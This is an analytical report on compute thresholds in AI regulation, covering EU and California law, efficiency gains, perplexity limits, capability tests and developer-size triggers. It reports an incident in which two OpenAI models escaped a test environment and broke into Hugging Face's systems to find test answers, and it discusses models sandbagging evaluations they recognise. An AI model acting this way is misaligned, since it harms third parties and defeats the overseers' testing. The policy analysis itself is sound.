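Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this, which is that efficiency gains are available to everyone, including the developers with the most compute. If a new method lets a small developer do three times as much with 10²⁴ FLOP, a large developer can use it with 10²⁶ FLOP and stay ahead. The most capable models would still come from the largest training runs, and a threshold would cover them.

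Scale dependence makes the reply stronger, since methods that save more in large runs widen the lead of developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped these developers more than smaller ones. There is also some evidence that small developers can't easily find the best methods themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that, in a survey of past advances, the largest took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Distillation fits this pattern too, because someone has to train the teacher model first.

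The reply is convincing about companies but less so about individual training runs. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, reportedly including RL. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because a company needs huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A company's total stock of chips may therefore remain a good predictor of whether it will lead, even as the compute in its latest model becomes a poor one. The laws count only the compute that went into the model and leave out the thousands of experiments from which the developer learned to train it with so little compute.

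Even if the largest runs do lead, the reply is limited because many dangers depend on a model's absolute level of skill. If a certain level is enough to help someone make a pathogen, a model with that skill is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower never uses more than 10²⁵. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level in about four years, and if it improves tenfold, in two. By then the leader will have moved on and may have built better defences with its newer models, but a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would never have applied to the follower.

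## What compute thresholds have caught and missed

Compute thresholds have picked out the leading AI companies fairly well, but they are less reliable for individual models. By mid-2025, more than 30 models from a dozen developers were above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier. The best-known AI incident of that year also fell outside California's law, though mainly because of how the law defines an incident.

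### How many models crossed each line

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, it covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold, from 12 developers. About two appeared each month during 2024. Although the number of models grew quickly, the number of developers stayed within the range expected by the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, who thought its safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

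In 2025, shortly before the EU duties took effect, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published a forecast of how much compute the industry would use for training and how developers would divide it among models. The last column gives their 90 percent intervals.

| Line (FLOP) | Models above it when officials chose it | Count in mid-2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | One or two | More than 30 | 103 to 306 |
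| 10²⁶ | None known | A few | 45 to 148 |

The forecast for 10²⁵ could come true with little acceleration in model releases. Adding two models a month to the 30 counted in June 2025 gives 114 by the end of 2028, just inside the forecast range, and reaching 200 would take about four a month. The forecast for 10²⁶ would require much faster growth. In mid-2025, outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at several times 10²⁶, and GPT-4.5 was probably above that threshold too.

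These counts rely on guesses because the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, and an error shared by all the guesses can change a count a great deal. Suppose an outsider's guesses for 20 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so that ten models appear to be above 10²⁶. If every guess is three times too high, only five models are actually above 10²⁶.

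### The Claude models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had made roughly this mistake about Claude. According to IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, as backslashN notes.

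McCandlish named no models and gave no individual totals. Six models out of ten would count as "most", and a model can advance the frontier at release without being the company's strongest that year. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Some of Anthropic's frontier models therefore fell below California's line, but outsiders can't tell which ones, or whether they include its strongest.

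Nesov's estimates show how far off a careful outsider can be. Nesov originally estimated that the first Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used half as much computing hardware as first assumed, and that the chips had worked with 16-bit numbers, which they process at half the speed of 8-bit ones. These changes cut the estimate to about a quarter, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which moves the models from well above the threshold to just below it.

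The disclosure makes Anthropic look unusually efficient. But it also gives competitors useful information and strengthens the case for regulating more of Anthropic's models, so the company had reasons to keep quiet. McCandlish acknowledged the competitive disadvantage.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations doesn't count as one. The law therefore required no such report for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, although Anthropic publishes similar documents anyway. Any of these models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP would still come under the EU's rules, but "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could be above or below that threshold.

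backslashN calls the news bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the proposals described earlier include, would have stopped none of the models below 10²⁶. A licence requirement at 10²⁵ might have covered many of them.

Nesov is less pessimistic, because what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation would need more than nine months to do that. However, Nesov's figures for training compute and efficiency are both guesses, and another threefold gain in efficiency would cut the time to about three months.

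### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that California's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident or the similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards.

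McCandlish blames the compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules. In IT之家's summary, the problem was relying on 10²⁶ operations alone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports a less specific explanation from the state, which said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could refer to compute, but more naturally refers to the amount of harm.

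The statute supports the second reading. Frontier developers have to report "critical safety incidents", and SB 53 defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

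According to the National Law Review, the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing for a hearing held a few weeks after the break-in, also describes the reporting duty in terms of death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

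As far as anyone has reported, the break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it doesn't fit the first three kinds. Whether it fits the fourth is arguable. The models got around OpenAI's controls by exploiting a software flaw, which may not count as deceiving the developer. The state would also have to show that the models had made a catastrophe more likely.

All four kinds of incident concern frontier models, so the compute threshold could also have excluded the break-in. Whether it did depends on how much compute OpenAI used to train the two models, which OpenAI keeps secret. But the definition of an incident was probably enough to exclude the break-in, and if so, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would not by itself have obliged OpenAI to report it.

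SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the same 10²⁶ threshold but a wider definition. It would have counted a model acting without a user's request if that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. The break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

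In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. This request does not address the compute threshold either. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches the Hugging Face break-in and includes no minimum level of damage.

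The gap is embarrassing because SB 53 is meant to supply information. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 tries to ease this problem by making companies produce evidence about risks that can inform later laws. In this case, the evidence reached the public only because OpenAI chose to release it.

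### What California's review would change

Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety rules in September, and the state published the results on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and widen incident reporting. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release.

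Standards for all companies would make the compute threshold less important, and wider reporting would address the law's definition of an incident. The state seems to consider both parts of the law too narrow. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). Newsom presents the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, so none of them is law yet.

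The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a separate review of the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, the department must advise the legislature on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It should prefer a definition that is simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. The definition must also align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, so a federal threshold of 10²⁵ would put pressure on California to adopt the same number.

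A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. It does worse on the third, as the mistaken estimates for Claude suggest, although a cloud provider with access to the chips could estimate training compute much more accurately than an outsider who sees only the finished model. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish's disclosure. The department can still consider both, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

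### The objection that a lower line would catch startups

A lower threshold would catch more of the capable models, but also more harmless ones. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Anthropic supports. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. The rules would therefore cover developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Complying costs a small company about as much as a large one, so the established laboratories would gain an advantage.

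Startups can reach 10²⁵ operations. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, reported in 2023 that it had used about that much compute to train Inflection-2, and the French company Mistral reached that level within a year of its founding. Both had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but at the rental price used earlier, the chips for such a run cost only about $14 million. As computing gets cheaper, many more companies will be able to afford one.

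The hundredfold gap is a weaker part of the argument. If some frontier Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was less than a factor of ten below them. Efficiency varies so much between developers that a regulator who wants to catch most frontier models needs at least that much margin.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered Sacks directly. McCandlish came closest four days later, saying that a 10²⁵ line would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. If that is right, more of its models fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where moving the line would affect them. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its large rivals, but it doesn't address startups.

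The money test in Anthropic's June framework is a better answer, because it would exempt almost any company ordinarily called a startup. The leaked federal bill has two tiers of developer, so a small company above the line could still have lighter duties. Sacks's objection applies to those duties, and how serious it is depends on what they cost. Publishing a document is cheap for a company that has just spent $14 million on chips, but hiring outside evaluators every 180 days may not be.

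### Testing Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker's 2024 case against compute thresholds began with the changing relation between compute and performance. Within about a year, small models had overtaken much larger ones. One was Llama 3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B with about a fifth of its training compute. Hooker also argued that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, so there is no reason to expect danger to begin at a particular power of ten. No model in use at the time had reached 10²⁶, and Hooker objected that a line there was aimed at imagined future risks instead of the harms of existing models. (Hooker then led the research arm of Cohere, which had a stake in the matter.)

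Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, then choose safeguards based on tests of the models above the threshold. Most mistakes at the first stage are tolerable if the threshold is low enough and the regulator keeps adjusting it.

The ten models compared earlier, released in 2023 and 2024, partly support Hooker's argument. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP catches Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4 and Mistral Large. But the three models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1-70B, so the threshold catches only one of the top three. Picking three models at random would catch 0.9 of them on average.

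This test is harsh because the sample is tiny, several scores are close together, and the table omits the leading closed models of 2024 because their compute was unknown. A compute threshold does much better with a wider range of models. By the odds worked out earlier, if two models are from the same generation, the one trained with a hundred times the compute is more capable 99 percent of the time.

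Across model generations, the EU's threshold has clearly misclassified models in both directions. It covers Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 128, but misses the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out a year later, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 145. EU officials can correct both mistakes case by case, but California's law has no such remedy, so a bad threshold does more damage there.

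McCandlish's disclosure supports Hooker's main claim, that the relation between compute and capability was changing too fast for a fixed threshold to work. It also fits Heim and Koessler's view that thresholds should be used only if they are adjusted. Lawmakers have mostly ignored that condition. The EU has kept 10²⁵ for three years, and California adopted 10²⁶ in 2025, two years after the Biden administration chose it as a temporary figure.

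Adjusting the threshold for the threefold yearly efficiency gain used earlier would have lowered it from 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 to about 3 × 10²⁴ by December 2026. Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ would offset only about two of those three years of gains. But a run of 3 × 10²⁴ costs around $4 million in chip rental, and a threshold that low without a money test would make Sacks's objection much stronger. The calculation also assumes that 10²⁶ was the right level in 2023, and nobody gave any evidence that it was.

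The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence in this dispute than McCandlish's account implies. Either Hooker's recommendations or a lower compute threshold would have changed which models the law covered, but the law still would not have required a report. The failure came at the second stage of Heim and Koessler's scheme, in which a regulator is supposed to find out what the models above the threshold can do. California barely has this stage, because SB 53 leaves the testing to the companies. The EU is closer to the scheme, because it requires safety tests for models above its threshold.

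Heim and Koessler's position holds up better against these results than Hooker's broader prediction that thresholds would fail to reduce risk. Nobody has shown whether compute thresholds have prevented any harm, and the duties have applied for too short a time to tell. The 10²⁶ threshold is harder to defend because it misses frontier models, which makes it too loose as a first filter, however easy it is to apply.

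Specialists may disagree less about the principle than this dispute suggests. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies building very advanced AI, including registering training runs above a certain size with the government. Respondents on average agreed with each practice, and 98 percent favoured testing models for dangerous capabilities. Heim co-wrote the survey, and just over half of the 92 people invited responded, so critics may be underrepresented. Schuett and colleagues also named no amount of compute and didn't ask what should happen to a model above the threshold, which is where Hooker, Sacks and Anthropic disagree.

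## Measures proposed beside or instead of training compute

The main alternatives to training compute are pretraining loss, capability tests and the size of the developer. A good measure follows capability closely, is known to the developer before training ends, can be checked by outsiders, means the same thing at every developer, and is hard to manipulate. Capability tests follow capability most closely, but someone first has to decide which models to test, and training compute is still the most practical measure for that.

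### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) also includes OpenAI's figures, although publishing them shows competitors where the company stands.

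The figures give the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

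The best argument for loss is that it reflects better training methods and data, which a compute count leaves out. A compute threshold gets laxer as methods improve, but a loss of 0.70 on the same text means the same skill at prediction in any year. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer can also forecast loss fairly early from smaller runs and watch it fall during training, so the developer could stop a run just before the limit.

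Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning (RL). The first objection is the best documented, because large-scale RL has raised capability scores a great deal with almost no change in loss. If a limit held back only pretraining, developers would have a strong reason to put more effort into RL, which has its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a point from Anthropic's reply, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

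In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce an AI that does AI research better than people. That AI could then help build even more capable ones without any developer breaking the perplexity limit.

### Losses on different text

Pachocki acknowledges that loss is hard to compare between developers. One reason is that some tokens, such as a closing bracket in a program, are easier to predict than others, such as a person's name, and test texts contain different shares of each. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A has an average loss of 0.10 on easy tokens and 2.0 on hard ones, while model B is worse at both, with 0.12 and 2.4. If model A is tested on a text where 60 percent of the tokens are easy, and model B on one where 90 percent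 are, A's average loss is 0.86 and B's is about 0.35, so the worse model appears better.

| Model | Loss on the first text | Loss on the second text |
|---|---|---|
| A (better) | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| B (worse) | 0.35 | 1.03 |

Model A does better than model B on both texts. But if A's developer publishes only its result on the second text, 0.86, and B's developer publishes only its result on the first, 0.35, B looks much better. Published figures for real models differ in this way. GPT-4o's loss is more than three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two have similar capability scores.

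Using the same text would not be enough, because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, for a total loss of 120 each. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second developer, even though both models predict the passage equally well.

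Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.20 for both. OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that this adjustment was easy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test text without much trouble. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the text is harder because a model trained on similar material will do better on it, and a published text may end up in the training data. The text would therefore have to stay secret, and someone other than the developers would have to run the test.

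### The faster fall since early 2026

METR's Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. At the new rate, a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a similar break. In December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use long answers. Improving this skill can raise a developer's test scores while its loss stays flat. OpenAI may have gained mostly this way before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, in which case its scores could have risen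 fairly steadily throughout. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

Forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, using two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures fit this fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If gw is right, the sevenfold rate is unlikely to last and would be a poor basis for predicting when models will reach 0.69. A limit on loss itself would work under either explanation.

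### Making a model look worse

A developer facing a loss limit wants its model to look bad at prediction, and a bad result is much easier to fake than a good one. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If it gives tokens containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on text with a Z in it is infinite. In practice, a milder version would be enough. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the average loss rises by about 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would then measure about 0.75, and most users would hardly notice the missing letter.

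Auditors would probably spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it isn't clear what counts as cheating, such as when a developer trains its model to predict several tokens at a time. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible measures, except when someone deliberately sabotages the result on a known dataset.

A loss limit also lets unused progress build up. If methods improve threefold a year and developers stay at the limit for 18 months, the first run after that could get about five times as much from each operation as the last run before. Someone could also steal the better methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every plan for slowing AI has this kind of problem. They support the limit anyway, because delay gives people more time and developers could amend a weak standard later, but they would prefer a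 version that also restricts work on better pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather limit compute or delay deployment.

Unlike the compute thresholds in current law, Pachocki's limit would stop developers from going further. It would be more useful as a reason to test a model, and setting it wrongly would then be less risky. A compute threshold misses models with an unusually low loss for their compute.

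### Capability tests and indices

A capability test measures the dangerous skill itself, or something close to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons risk in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Several developers have published safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards they would require.

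Test scores have an advantage over compute because they measure a skill regardless of where it came from. They reflect better data, distillation, RL and tools if the testers use the model properly. Outsiders can also test any model that is on sale without knowing how the developer trained it. A regulator could therefore use public scores to find models such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is below the EU's compute threshold but more capable than many models above it.

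A capability index gives a regulator a single score to compare with a threshold, but that score is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an uncertainty range for nearly every score. If a law had set the threshold at 150, which is GPT-5's score by definition, only Gemini 3 Pro among the models released by the end of 2025 would have had a range entirely above it. Seven others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had ranges that spanned it. An index also measures general skill, so it would be of little use for assessing a genome model.

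A law that used an index such as Epoch AI's would have to name who calculates it. Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch's index that uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a threshold near the top of an old test will not separate strong models from much stronger ones. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. No model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the MMLU score rose by less than 4 points, while the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by more than 11.

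Replacing a flawed test doesn't always help. In February 2026, OpenAI dropped a standard programming test because some of its tasks were flawed and others had leaked into training data, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. If all of those tasks rejected correct answers, a perfect model would score about 70 percent, and a law with a threshold of 75 percent would never apply to anyone. OpenAI warns that such flaws can mislead safety decisions, including its own.

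Testers can also fail to bring out what a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. A model that usually fails on one attempt may succeed for a user who lets it try 50 times. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that the British government's testers had only shallow access to that model, and that users with more time and newer techniques might find dangerous abilities that such testers missed.

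A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave more carefully than usual or answer badly on purpose. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase in the next generation of models. If a model could complete 60 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognised four out of five of them as tests and deliberately failed those, it would score 12 percent.

Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is. But saturated tests, weak elicitation and test awareness all make it look less capable, which produces false negatives, the more serious kind of error. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks it. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supports rules that depend on capabilities but says that evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities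 are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, says that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, and METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. So readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

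*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this kind of access routine. It defines four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. The top two are not yet feasible, so a regulator would have to accept test results from a company that could still be hiding something important.

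### The size of the developer

A rule can also apply to companies above a certain size, whatever they train. California and New York use revenue, but only in combination with compute, and Anthropic's framework would add research spending as an alternative to revenue. A company knows its revenue and research spending long before it finishes training a model, and auditors already check its accounts.

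The best reason for looking at companies comes from Brundage and colleagues: risk depends on a developer's security and management as well as on its models, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. A rule based on company size would cover every model at a large company, including the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and would avoid arguments about whether a teacher model's compute counts.

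The best argument against using developer size is that it is a poor indicator of what a developer can build. The non-profit Arc Institute made the genome model Evo 2. A small team could also start with a model that someone else has released. The reinforcement learning DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost less than $1 million at the rental price used earlier, and more than quadrupled the model's score on a mathematics competition. A company that did the same with a downloaded model would be far below both of Anthropic's thresholds.

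A large company might also try to avoid the rule by moving its research into a subsidiary or recording the spending as something else. Lawmakers can mostly prevent this by counting related companies together, and tax authorities have long experience with such tactics. But no accounting rule can bring a small developer's model to regulators' attention.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check the figures. These measures could show that a company's AI development is about to speed up before any single model shows it. However, companies would first have to agree on what counts as research done by AI, which is much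 less clearly defined than a FLOP.

### Compute first, then tests

An invented example shows how Heim and Koessler's two stages, a compute threshold followed by tests, change the errors a rule produces. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 25 of them dangerous. A high threshold covers 100 models, including 10 dangerous ones. A lower threshold covers 300, including 20 dangerous ones. Good tests identify 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones, while weak tests identify 40 percent of the dangerous models.

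| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models with strict duties | Harmless models with strict duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| High line alone | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Low line alone | 0 | 20 | 280 |
| High line, then good tests | 100 | 8 | 9 |
| Low line, then good tests | 300 | 16 | 28 |
| Low line, then weak tests | 300 | 8 | 28 |

Using the low line with good tests puts strict duties on more of the dangerous models and fewer of the harmless ones than using the high line alone, but it requires 300 tests. Using the low line with weak tests identifies no more dangerous models than using the high line with good tests, and it requires three times as many tests. A regulator with a small budget should therefore make sure its tests work before it lowers the line.

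Whatever the tests are like, this approach can't find dangerous models below the line. Lawmakers could add other triggers, so that a model needs testing if it exceeds the compute line or has a high public score or comes from a large developer. The word "or" makes a big difference. Suppose two triggers each miss 30 percent of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. A rule that applies when either trigger is met misses 9 percent, but a rule that requires both misses 51 percent. California's heavier duties require both high compute and high revenue, which protects startups at the cost of more false negatives. (The 9 percent is optimistic for compute and revenue, because a small company that distils someone else's model would escape both.)

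The EU comes closest to a rule with several triggers. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold because of its test scores or number of users. This leaves room for judgement, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

### Moving the line

A lower threshold, such as Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ FLOP, makes the most sense when crossing it mainly triggers tests. Sacks's objection is strongest when the tests are expensive and the developer is small, so making the first round of tests cheap would address much of it.

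A lower threshold will also go out of date, but the law could keep lowering it automatically. If the threshold started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ after about two years and 10²³ after about four. Developers could plan for the changes, and legislatures would not have to vote on each one. But the rate of progress is uncertain, and a threshold of 10²³ would cover university projects.

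Letting an agency override the schedule would help with both problems. The schedule would still matter because it would apply if the agency did nothing. Under current laws, inaction weakens the rules every year as methods improve, whereas a falling threshold would keep them closer to their original strength.

An agency could also choose a reference model, the least capable one it thinks worth testing, and find out each year the least training compute anyone has used to match its scores. It would then set the threshold slightly below that amount. The threshold would reflect actual progress in training methods, including reinforcement learning, but the agency would need reliable compute figures, which companies keep secret. A single unusually efficient model could also lower the threshold too far.

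### Counting inference

Since a model can do better by working longer on each answer, one obvious repair is to add inference compute to the training total.

A simple sum of training and inference compute would be almost meaningless, because a popular model that answers billions of easy questions would have a larger total than a dangerous one that works on a few hard ones. A weighted total makes more sense. In the board game Hex, 15 times the inference compute can replace 10 times the training compute. At that rate, multiplying the inference compute per answer by k is equivalent to multiplying the training compute by about k^0.85. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 100 times its normal inference compute would count as 5 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold.

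However, that rate doesn't hold for other tasks, and the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Accounting for inference in the tests is more practical. A law could require developers to test each model with the tools they offer and at least the largest inference budget they sell. For models that anyone can download, the regulator would have to choose the budget.

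### The candidates side by side

| Measure | Closeness to capability | Known before training ends | Outside checks | Comparison between developers | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good for large differences, poor for small ones | Yes, from the training plan | Possible through cloud providers and chip records | Good if laws count the same operations | Hard to hide a large run, easier to shift work to a teacher model |
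| Pretraining loss | Reflects better methods and data, misses RL and tools | Developers can forecast it and watch it during training | Require access to the pretrained model | Poor without a shared text and a common unit | Easy to worsen on purpose, though auditors may notice |
| Capability tests | Closest, if testers elicit well | No | Easy for models on sale, hard for internal ones | Good with equal tools and inference budgets | Developers can test weakly, and models may hold back |
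| Capability index | Close for general skill, poor for specialised models | No | Easy for models on sale, hard for internal ones | Good if one body calculates it | Harder than for a single test |
| Developer size | Weak | Yes | Easy through audited accounts | Good | Possible by splitting a company or relabelling spending |
| Compute line, then tests | Close above the line, blind below it | The line is, the test results are not | Needed at both stages | Good if the tests are standard | Evading either stage is enough |
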